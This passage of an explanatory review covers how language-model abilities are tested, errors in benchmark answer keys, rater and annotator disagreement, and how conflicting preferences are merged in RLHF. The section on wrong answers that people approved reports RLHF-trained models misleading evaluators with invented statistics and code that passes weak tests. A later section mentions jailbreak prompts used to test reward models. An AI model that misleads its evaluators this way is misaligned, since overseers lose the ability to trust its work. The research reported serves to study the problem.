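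In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared these methods in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models generally did better when the researchers read the probabilities than when they asked the models. Some did no better than chance when asked, including every Pythia and OLMo model tested.

The question adds what Hu and Frank call a task demand, a difficulty unrelated to the ability being measured. The model has to interpret the question and link each sentence to a number before it can answer. In an arithmetic test, using larger numbers is ordinary difficulty because it makes the arithmetic itself harder. Turning the sums into stories adds a task demand because the test then requires reading as well.

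Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would hurt weaker models more, as they hurt younger children more. The gap between reading a model's probabilities and asking it tended to shrink as models grew, although the statistical evidence was modest on grammar (p = 0.046). In a separate test of predicting the last word of a passage, they followed one model through its training and found that reading the probabilities revealed the ability earlier than asking did.

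They found a similar pattern when they compared choosing an answer with producing one, but there the evidence for hidden ability is weaker. Suppose a model can solve a share k of the problems and has no idea about the rest. If it has to write the answer, it scores k. If it chooses between two options, it also gets half of the rest right by luck:

score when choosing = k + (1 - k)/2

A weak model, with k = 0.1, scores 10% when writing and 55% when choosing. A strong one, with k = 0.9, scores 90% and 95%. Hu and Frank measured gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On that scale, the gap is 2.40 for the weak model and 0.75 for the strong one. The gap is smaller for the stronger model, as they predicted, even though neither model has hidden ability.

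In a problem similar to one of their reasoning tests, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave other answers much higher probabilities, so this is weak evidence that they could solve the problem. Luck can't explain the gap between the two methods on grammar, because guessing would score 50% under both.

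Hu and Frank tested models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and they used only one wording of the grammar question. The result may therefore be weak evidence about a modern chatbot's grammar, but it does show that two reasonable tests of the same ability can lead to different conclusions.

People using a chatbot see only what it writes, so an ability that appears only in the probabilities does not help them. It matters more to a developer, because a model that has learned the grammar but can't handle the question may only need a different question, while one that hasn't learned the grammar needs more training.

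### Nested sentences and equal instructions

Comparisons between models and people can mislead when the two are tested differently. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested eight language models on sentences with one clause inside another. A simple example is "The keys that the man holds are rusty". The verb in the inner clause must agree with "man", so a model passes if it gives "holds" a higher probability than "hold".

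The models were almost perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together. But when the researchers put three more words between them, as in "the man near the cabinets holds", the models chose the right verb less than half the time. That is worse than guessing, so they were probably following a misleading cue, such as the nearest noun. People did better on these sentences, and Lakretz and colleagues called the models' handling of grammar brittle.

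The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) therefore gave models a few examples in the prompt. Large models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

Copying from the prompt is unlikely to explain the models' whole improvement, because Lampinen found that the prompt still helped when its vocabulary and sentence structures changed. The examples may still have taught the models something, rather than only revealing what they could already do, but the people may have learned from their training too. When Lampinen reanalysed the human data, he found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

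This undermines the original comparison, which compared trained people with untrained models. It doesn't prove that models process nested sentences as people do, or that smaller models would benefit as much.

### Letter puzzles with a new alphabet

Matching the instructions is not always enough, because the same step can be easy for people and hard for a model. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with a dispute about analogies. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person at several kinds of puzzle. In one, the solver sees how a string of letters changes and makes the same change to another string. If ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places.

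Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. Suppose it begins K, T, M, R, W, F. If KTM becomes KTR, then MRW should become MRF, because F follows W in the new order. Someone who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would answer MRX. The models did worse with shuffled alphabets, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting through an unfamiliar list of letters, and that models did this badly unless they could write and run code. People have to keep track of the letters too, but they can look back at the list and move along it one letter at a time.

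Counting is a side issue if the test is meant to measure whether a model notices that the last letter moves forward, because a model may notice this and then miscount. But keeping track of the new order is part of the ability if the test is meant to measure whether a model can apply a relation to unfamiliar material. Lewis and Mitchell's concern about generality is reasonable, because a model that has read millions of ordinary alphabets might succeed only with those.

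Researchers can tell the explanations apart by asking the model which letter follows W in the new alphabet, without any analogy. If it usually answers correctly but still fails the puzzles, trouble with counting is a poor explanation for the failures. If it fails both, the puzzles alone can't show that it is bad at analogies.

### Too little computation and competing methods

A model may also fail because it has too little room to work through the problem. A student who gets a long multiplication wrong in their head may get it right with pen and paper. Similarly, a language model often does better if it can write out intermediate steps before answering, because it can use each step to calculate the next.

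Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, a model that can repeat its internal calculations without producing any text. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks into jars and needed bigger jars because "the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The model and the sentence were the same each time, so the first answer was poor evidence that the model could never solve the problem.

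Sometimes a model has an ability but another process interferes with it. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small networks trained on addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. They found that a network could develop a general method while still retaining answers memorized earlier in training. Those answers interfered with new problems until further training removed them.

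### Success by an unfamiliar method

People can also dismiss a model's success. Suppose two programs correctly add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up each answer in a table with 10,000 entries, while the other uses a general procedure that no school teaches. Neither adds the way a person does, but only the first fails on 347 + 586.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that using a general method counts as competence even if no human would use it. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, because we know those best. But if we defined addition as something only a human brain can do, no experiment could show that a computer adds.

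A related mistake is to compare models with an exaggerated idea of what people can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013, when writing about comparisons between humans and animals, for defining an ability in human terms while also exaggerating how well humans perform. Lampinen's reanalysis suggests a possible example, since a critic might assume that any fluent speaker could handle the hardest nested sentences without practice.

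The remedy is to measure people on the same task. In the taarof study, for example, native Persian speakers gave the expected response only about 82% of the time. A model that did so 80% of the time would be about as good as they were, but would look clearly deficient against a standard of 100%. The models tested scored far below the native speakers, so they fell short even by the fairer standard.

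### Reasons to doubt hidden competence

People also make the opposite mistake of reading human abilities into a machine because it sounds human. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, warn that this tendency is deeply ingrained, even among researchers. Both mistakes can come from evaluating models on tests designed for humans. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) criticises the assumption that developers should use such tests. A human test can underrate a model that has trouble with the format, or overrate one that passes without the ability the test measures in people.

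A model may pass a test by using a shortcut, such as relying on a word that happens to occur more often in correct answers. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) attributes the models' accurate answers largely to shortcuts based on statistical patterns in text. Relying on such patterns is a problem if they stop working when the questions change, but counting a method as a shortcut simply because people learn differently would be mechanistic chauvinism.

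*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) distinguishes between judging whether someone's words suit a situation and producing suitable words. Success at one may not carry over to the other, so a model that recognizes a tactful reply might not write one. Researchers often test only one of these abilities and then draw conclusions about a model's language ability in general.

Another worry is that a defender can explain away any failure. If a model gets a question wrong, perhaps the wording confused it, or it needed more steps, or it lacked an example. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for such an explanation. The supposed obstacle must actually lower performance, and it must be separate from the ability in question. In practice, this means that the explanation should predict what will fix the failure:

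| Explanation for the failure | Change that should help | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't handle the form of the question | Compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers | It still favours the wrong answers |
| People had practice and the model did not | Give the model comparable examples | It still does much worse than people |
| The model can't count through a new alphabet | Number the letters, or let it run code | It still chooses the wrong letters |
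| The model had too little room to work | Allow more intermediate steps | Its accuracy stays the same |
| The model doesn't understand the language | Ask the same thing in a language it handles well | It still fails |

A failed fix isn't conclusive, since there may be another obstacle. But each failed fix should lower confidence that the ability is there. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. With suitable help, a model that has it would pass 90% of the time, and one that lacks it would pass 30% of the time. The chance that the model has the ability is then

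- 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% if it passes
- 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5% if it fails.

If the help given to a model reveals the answer, models with the ability and models without it pass equally often, so the result can't distinguish them. Researchers should therefore choose the help before seeing the results, and check that a system known to lack the ability still fails when given the same help.

*ADAGE* (2026), a multiple-choice test of reasoning by analogy in several languages, offers the explanation in the table's last row. In Amharic, the best model got 41.3% right, when guessing would give 25%. The paper attributes the low scores to the models' poor Amharic rather than poor reasoning. There is good evidence that the models were close to guessing, since their mistakes were spread almost evenly over three kinds of wrong answer, and even some large models strongly favoured certain positions in the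 list of answers.

But that evidence doesn't show that the models would have reasoned well if they had understood the questions. They did much better in Japanese, which might suggest that they can draw the analogies. *ADAGE* notes, however, that the models may have seen more about Japanese proverbs in training, so part of that success could come from familiarity.

### The user's norms are part of the task

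An unwelcome answer may be a failure even if the model has the relevant ability, because the user sets much of the standard for an assistant's performance. If someone asks for a 100-word summary and gets 400 accurate words, the model has failed at part of the task. Evidence that it can summarize well under other conditions doesn't make that summary more useful.

If a teacher has asked the class to practise full sentences, "In the tree" is the wrong answer to the squirrel question, but it isn't evidence that the child can't think logically. Similarly, a rater can be right to give an answer a low score but wrong to conclude that the model lacks an ability.

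Norms that users never mention can matter just as much. An Iranian user would reasonably expect a chatbot to recognize the politeness custom of taarof, so a reply that breaks it shouldn't be excused as a different kind of politeness.

Some of a rater's unstated expectations deserve more weight than others. A rater may expect a familiar layout only because they have never seen another one, or may dislike a dialect that the user chose. Raters can fairly judge an answer by an expectation if the user wants it met or if meeting it makes the answer more useful, but not if the expectation rests on a false belief about the subject. An independent check can sometimes reveal such a belief.

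### Tests that could fail

Suppose a chatbot draws up a timetable for a league of eight teams. The order of the matches looks haphazard, and a rater gives the timetable a low score. Three tests would help show whether the chatbot made a mistake or used a sound method that the rater didn't recognize.

**Does the output meet an agreed goal?** The league's organizers might require that every team meets every other exactly once and that no team plays twice in a round. Eight teams need 28 matches, which fit into seven rounds. Anyone can check these conditions without knowing how the chatbot arranged the matches. If one pair of teams never meets, the timetable is wrong, even if the method was clever. People should agree on the goal before they see the output. Otherwise, someone defending the output could choose a goal that it happens to meet.

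**Does the behaviour generalize?** The chatbot may have reproduced an eight-team timetable from its training data. The organizers could test this by asking for a nine-team timetable, which needs 36 matches over nine rounds with one team resting each round, and then for timetables with other numbers of teams. A shortcut that worked on half of all new cases would pass ten independent cases only about once in 1,000 attempts. The new cases have to differ in ways that would expose the shortcut, since ten more timetables for eight teams would show very little.

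**Does the result hold under matched conditions?** If the organizers want to compare the chatbot with people, they should give both the same rules, examples and chances to correct mistakes. The same conditions may still affect them differently. People might need paper to keep track of the matches, and the chatbot might need room for intermediate steps. Withholding either would test something other than the ability to make a timetable.

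A chatbot that passes all three tests has probably found a sound method, even if no person would use it. The rater may still be right that the timetable is hard to read. Sorting the matches by team could fix that without changing which teams meet in which round.

Researchers can sometimes add evidence from inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known test for children, in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is away. A model that answers that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard may be tracking his belief, or may have seen the puzzle before. Researchers can look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that represents Maxi's belief separately from the chocolate's real location, and then alter that pattern. If the model's answer changes to the green cupboard, the answer probably depends on the pattern.

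Finding the pattern without altering it would be weaker evidence, because a model can contain information it doesn't use. Altering the pattern requires access to the model's internal workings, so most such studies cover small models and narrow tasks.

For many requests, there is no internal evidence and no goal that everyone would accept. If a chatbot writes a strange poem, researchers can check whether it can also write a conventional one and repeat the unusual effect on another subject. Success would suggest that the strangeness wasn't an accident, though the person who asked for the poem could still reasonably dislike it.

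## Who was right when models and raters differed?

Outside evidence can sometimes settle a disagreement between a model and its raters. A physicist can repeat a calculation, a programmer can run the code, and a doctor can consult clinical trial results. Checks like these have shown that the model was right in some cases and the raters were right in others.

### Physics problems with mistaken solutions

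*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to a day, and most answers were numbers that were hard to guess.

At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, all of Astra's answers to those problems turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

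This is strong evidence because the answers are so specific. If a specialist's corrected calculation gives the same long number as Astra's, the most likely explanation is that both are right. The evidence would be stronger if the specialists had reworked their solutions without knowing Astra's answers, since people tend to stop looking for errors once they reach the number they expect. If Astra and a specialist made the same mistake, it could also have gone unnoticed because their answers would have matched.

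Astra made mistakes too. Without web access, it failed four problems and wrongly dismissed two of them as impossible. Weaker agents failed far more often. Even with web access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed 23 of the 50 problems and GLM 5.3 failed 29.

### Errors in answer keys

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, also depend on human judgment, because people write the answer keys. One of the best known is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many fields. Under the instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reviewers were to discard any question with a short, exact answer if a model got it right. They did not have to confirm the answer themselves if that would take more than five minutes.

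A filter that removes questions when a model's answer matches the key increases the share of wrong keys. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. If no model gives the wrong answer listed in a key, all 50 questions with wrong keys remain. Their share rises from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240).

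One HLE question concerns the angles between four stars as they appear to two observers in relative motion. It asks for (1 - cos θ14)/(1 - cos θ34), where θ14 is the angle between stars 1 and 4 for the second observer. The answer key gave -√2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 - √2. No cosine is greater than 1, so the numerator and denominator can't be negative, and the key must be wrong.

The model's answer is also easy to confirm. Write s14 for 1 - cos θ14, and so on for the other pairs. In relativity, a change in the observer's motion multiplies each of these values by one factor for each star in the pair. The products s12 × s34 and s14 × s23 both involve all four stars, so they change by the same amount. They are equal for the first observer, who sees the same angle between every pair, and so they are equal for the second. The second observer sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle, which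 makes s12 = 1, and stars 2 and 3 at 135 degrees, which makes s23 = 1 + √2/2. Therefore

s14/s34 = s12/s23 = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 - √2

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks. For four of them, doctoral students examined 250 questions on which the original graders had marked GPT-5.6 Sol wrong.

| Benchmark | Marked wrong | Faulty question or key | Grading error | Model error |
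|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

In a grading error, the answer key was right but the grader rejected a correct answer. For example, an automatic grader gave the model no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity in a different form, √6P/18.

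The table does not show that the model was right in 238 cases. Some of the 143 faulty questions had a wrong answer key, but others were ambiguous or left out necessary information. Reviewers counted a question as faulty even if the model's answer was also wrong. They also saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. When two people reviewed the same case, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third person decided.

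After Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty HLE questions, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this rise is not separate evidence that the reviewers were right. If a model scores zero on 86 of 202 questions, removing those questions would raise an average of 47.3% to 82.3% even if nothing was wrong with them.

The reviews of the other two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, are more informative because experts examined every question in the sample, including those the model had answered correctly. They found faults in 21 of 56 CritPt questions and 30 of 50 CMT-Benchmark questions. The official CritPt solutions were not public, so the experts worked out their own, with AI help if they wanted it. They repaired 19 of the 21 faulty CritPt questions and dropped the other two. On the remaining 54 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers matched the experts' 87.5% of the time.

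When the answer key is wrong, the model's answer can also be wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of HLE in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not reach a firm verdict on 689. Some revisions changed only the worked explanation. On text questions where they changed the question or answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, so it was still wrong on nearly half.

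Estimates of how many HLE keys are wrong depend on what counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible answers in 16 of 99 HLE physics questions. Ansari and colleagues classed a much higher proportion of questions as faulty (86 of 202), but they also counted ambiguous ones. One question about metal fatigue, for example, required solvers to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed 10 million, although one million is an equally standard choice.

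### When a disagreement casts doubt on the key

How suspicious we should be of a key depends on how good the model is. Suppose a share e of the keys are wrong, a share m of the model's answers are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. Leaving out questions on which both are wrong,

chance that the key is wrong when they disagree = e(1 - m)/(e(1 - m) + m(1 - e))

If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and the model gets half the questions wrong, the model is right in only 5% of its disagreements with the key. If the model gets only 2% of the questions wrong, it is right in 72% of them.

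Checks of answer keys have also produced very different results. For *Physics* (2025), a university-level benchmark, researchers looked for cases where two small Qwen models agreed with each other but not with the key. They checked the key's answer in 157 of these cases and confirmed only six errors (4%). They had already audited the key once, and two models from the same family may well make the same mistakes.

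*From Small to Large* (2026) gives a much higher figure for medical exams. On 94 questions, all twelve models were marked wrong and at least eight chose the same answer. An audit by AI models found fault with the answer key or the question in 59 of these (63%), and in 45 the reviewer's own answer matched the models'. The auditing models may have made the same errors as the models that took the exams, so clinicians would need to confirm the results.

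Rechecking the questions that nearly every model fails still takes little work and can uncover mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), it exposed two wrong answers in the key to a high-school statistics exam, though none in the keys to two other exams. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), question writers sometimes corrected their own answers after reading the models' replies.

We can't tell from this evidence how often models are generally right when they disagree with people. Many audits cover only answers that graders rejected, and people are more likely to report a case in which the model was surprisingly right. The most famous such case is from 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Commentators thought its 37th move in the second game might be a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and Go players came to admire the move. In the fourth game, AlphaGo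 made other moves that looked like mistakes and were mistakes. It lost that game, and those moves are much less famous.

To estimate a base rate, researchers would need a random sample of disagreements and judges who did not know which answer came from the model. They would also have to check some cases where the model and the people agreed, because both could be wrong.

### Wrong answers that people approved

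Training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' work from before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to test a program the model had written.

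The researchers compared these verdicts with more reliable ones. For the reading task, they used the judgments of several people who worked without a time limit. For the programs, they used an average of 34 tests per problem.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
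| Reading, with a reward model trained on public votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds, up from 540, so they had not become careless.

In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. In the programming task, the trained model's code was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on a few simple tests of their own. One of its programs passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easier to find.

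Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came mainly from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. As with sycophancy, training had rewarded the other models for pleasing people even when their answers were no better.

However, the programming reward was based on whether programs passed the two simplest tests, not on human ratings. The researchers chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people relied on tests like these. The result is therefore evidence about training on a weak check, and only indirect evidence about training on people's opinions. The models also date from 2023 and were small, with about seven billion parameters. The percentages are not estimates for today's chatbots or for evaluators with more time.

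### Correct advice that people rejected

People may also dislike an answer that is medically correct. Doctors in India often prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, although antibiotics do not work against viruses. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) studied what happens when a chatbot follows the clinical guidelines instead.

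In July 2024, researchers showed 100 adults at a large workplace in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about three imaginary patients: a man with a cold, a toddler with diarrhoea and a woman with tension headaches. In each pair, both chatbots gave the same correct diagnosis. One followed the guidelines, for example by recommending rest, fluids and steam inhalation for the cold. The other suggested treatments that were common locally but went against the guidelines: antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler and an injection for the headaches. Participants chose which chatbot's advice they would accept.

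In at least two of the three cases, 54% of participants preferred the advice that departed from the guidelines. The paper's summary describes this as a majority rejecting correct advice, but 54 people out of 100 is not significantly different from an even split. The difference by education was clearer, with 72% of participants without a degree favouring the chatbot that departed from the guidelines, compared with 36% of those with one.

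Some participants had false beliefs about medicine. One thought that antibiotics strengthen the immune system, and another said that they "are a guarantee". Others expected any consultation to end with a prescription. One said that after being advised to rest, they would need to see another doctor "for some real treatment".

Raghunath and colleagues then showed a different group of 100 people the same unsound advice beside correct advice with a short explanation. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. This time, 85% preferred the correct advice.

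The explanation may have corrected false beliefs, much as information about dialect changed how raters judged tweets. But it also warned participants about the other chatbot by explaining why the treatment that chatbot had recommended was unsuitable. Some participants may have trusted the chatbot simply because it gave reasons. One said the explanation showed it was "educated". Researchers could test this by giving the unsound advice an equally long explanation. They could also assign people to the two comparisons at random, although the two groups in this study were similar in age, sex and education.

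Not every objection was a medical error. One participant in the second group wanted medicine for the man with the cold because the man was under pressure to return to work. Clinical evidence can show that antibiotics won't get him back to the office sooner, but it can't be used to determine how much a missed day of work matters to him.

### Labels with no outside answer

No calculation or clinical trial can settle whether a politician's speech is emotional or a comment is rational. Researchers who need such labels have usually treated the human label as correct and any different label from the model as an error. This practice is a form of anthropocentric bias unless they have evidence that the human label is better.

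In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) looked at which texts caused the disagreements. They took 14 labelling tasks from published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about taxes. The three researchers and 13 AI models each labelled 100 texts per task, using the same written instructions.

Models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people. In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed with one another most, models matched a researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed. Two models picked at random would also have given different labels more often when the researchers were split (about 25% of the time) than when they were unanimous (7.5%).

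In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with US Supreme Court opinions. Three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind each opinion. Models agreed with the annotators most on the same five questions where the annotators agreed most with each other.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the texts or instructions causes much of the disagreement, but difficulty could produce the same pattern. People give different answers to a hard sum even though only one answer is right, and models may get it wrong for the same reasons.

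A further test adds support for ambiguity as an explanation. For one task with vague instructions, the researchers wrote more detailed ones, then they and the models labeled the texts again. Agreement among the three researchers (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more. Writing the instructions together may have brought the researchers' views closer, but that can't explain why the models' agreement with them rose. However, as with the detailed form that clinicians used to rate chatbots, the new instructions may have increased agreement by limiting everyone to one interpretation.

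*Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) compared AI labels with existing human labels for 2,459 replies to YouTube videos. The study combined four models with five versions of the instructions to make 20 AI annotators. Most of these matched the human labels about 85% of the time on whether a reply was rational.

If each of the 20 AI annotators had an 85% chance of matching the human label and their errors were independent, all 20 would have matched it on about 4% of replies, and at least 13 would have matched it on 99%. Instead, all 20 matched it on about 20% of replies, and at least 13 on about 80%. The annotators tended to agree with the human label together or depart from it together. Simulations fit best when, outside the easy replies, the annotators varied around their own most common answer instead of the human label.

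Stolwijk and colleagues interpret this as a shared bias. Some of the pattern comes from the design, because a model is likely to repeat its mistakes when given five versions of the same instructions. The human labels may also have been wrong in some cases, as the physics keys were. The comparison used only one set of human labels, so it cannot show whether other people would have agreed with the models. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are also older than many of those in the 2026 study.

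Even so, the shared departures could change a study's conclusions. The human labels showed no significant link between how rational a reply was and whether the video was satire. All the AI annotators' labels showed a positive link, and most differed from the human result by a statistically significant amount.

Models can share a bias in how they label ambiguous texts. Suppose people and models all give the same labels to 80 clear texts out of 100. On the other 20, each person answers "yes" half the time, while each model answers "yes" 90% of the time.

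| Who is compared | Agreement on clear texts | Agreement on ambiguous texts | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| A person and a model | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Two models | 100% | 82% | 96.4% |

Every disagreement concerns an ambiguous text, and models agree with people exactly as often as people agree with one another. The models would look equivalent to people by the main tests that Nakamura and colleagues used. But the models all lean strongly towards "yes". On the ambiguous texts, a model would give an average of 18 "yes" labels and a person 10.

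The figures from Nakamura and colleagues are consistent with a lean like this. If two models disagree about 25% of the time, that is roughly the rate we would see with 11 of the 13 models taking the same side on texts where the researchers had split two to one. The models might share a bias on those texts, or they might have detected something that one of the researchers missed.

Having 20 or more trained people label the disputed texts would help distinguish these explanations. If most of them chose the same label as the models, the original split among three researchers was probably due to chance or error. If they were evenly divided while the models kept giving the same answer, the models would have a lean that the people labeling didn't share, though the models' answer might still be defensible.

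## What should training do with conflicting ratings?

Many disagreements between raters have no independent answer to check against, but a developer still has to train the model on something. Developers usually merge the raters' choices into a single label or average reward. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that the major public preference datasets either have one rater per comparison or combine several raters' judgments into one label.

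Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose answer A and 40 choose answer B. A majority label records only "A", just as it would if all 100 had agreed. Training on the individual votes keeps more information, because the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two answers' scores. But if the two answers started out equally likely and the drift penalty β is 0.1, an ideally trained language model will choose A over B about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred A.

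### The Borda count

Merging votes can even produce a winner that most raters like less than another answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on each answer's average chance of beating the others.

For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

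| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters put A first. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards put B about 0.31 above A, which implies that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

Answer C causes the reversal. Nobody prefers C to B, but B wins enough of its comparisons with C to raise its reward above A's. If the developer left C out, A would get the higher reward.

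B may be a reasonable choice, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. A developer who wanted to avoid strong dislike might choose B deliberately, but in standard training the choice follows from the formula, and the developer may never notice it.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 0.6 and A would win. Paid raters who see one comparison at a time are unlikely to try this, but an organised group voting in a public arena might.

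The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair of answers. Many real datasets compare only two answers to each prompt, in which case the Borda winner is the majority's choice. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often real training reverses a majority preference.

### When the reasons are missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace the problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need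 the money.

Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each loses one point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% are low-income students who each gain ten. Mentioning the grant raises the average value by 0.2 × 10 - 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet 80% of users vote against it. A vote records which answer someone preferred but not how much the difference mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from such votes alone. They also warn against simply giving more weight to strong feelings, because people with extreme preferences would then have the most influence.

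If the chatbot knew which students might qualify, it could mention the grant to them and leave it out for everyone else. The two groups' wishes conflict only because the data don't include the reason for them.

Ratings can also conflict because raters followed different instructions that the training data leaves out. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When developers pool the two sets, the reward model gets no information about which standard a rater used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. For each jailbreak, the reward model scored a safe answer and a harmful one.

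| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Matched raters on helpfulness for ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model was nearly as good at judging helpfulness as the model trained on helpfulness alone, but it scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. A harmful answer can seem very helpful to someone who asked for it, and in the pooled rewards, that helpfulness could offset the harm.

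### Predicting a range of opinions

Alternatively, the reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' version, which they call the mean-and-variance model, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness ratings, 77% when it was trained on harmlessness ratings, and only 53% when it was trained on both. The drop showed that something was missing from the pooled data, even though the model was given no information that raters were using two standards.

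The researchers then judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its predicted range. With this rule, their best reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of jailbreaks and was almost as accurate on helpfulness as the standard pooled model. Without the rule, the same model did so in 32.1% of jailbreaks, which was worse than standard training.

Under a pessimistic rule, a few people's strong objections can block an answer that most people like. That may be sensible for instructions that could help someone hurt others, but it would also block many harmless political jokes.

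Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI raters to predict what share of people would prefer answer B to answer A. Surprisingly, this doesn't require several votes on each comparison. The AI rater predicts a share p and sees one vote, y, which is 1 for B and 0 for A. It then earns

reward = 1 - (p - y)²

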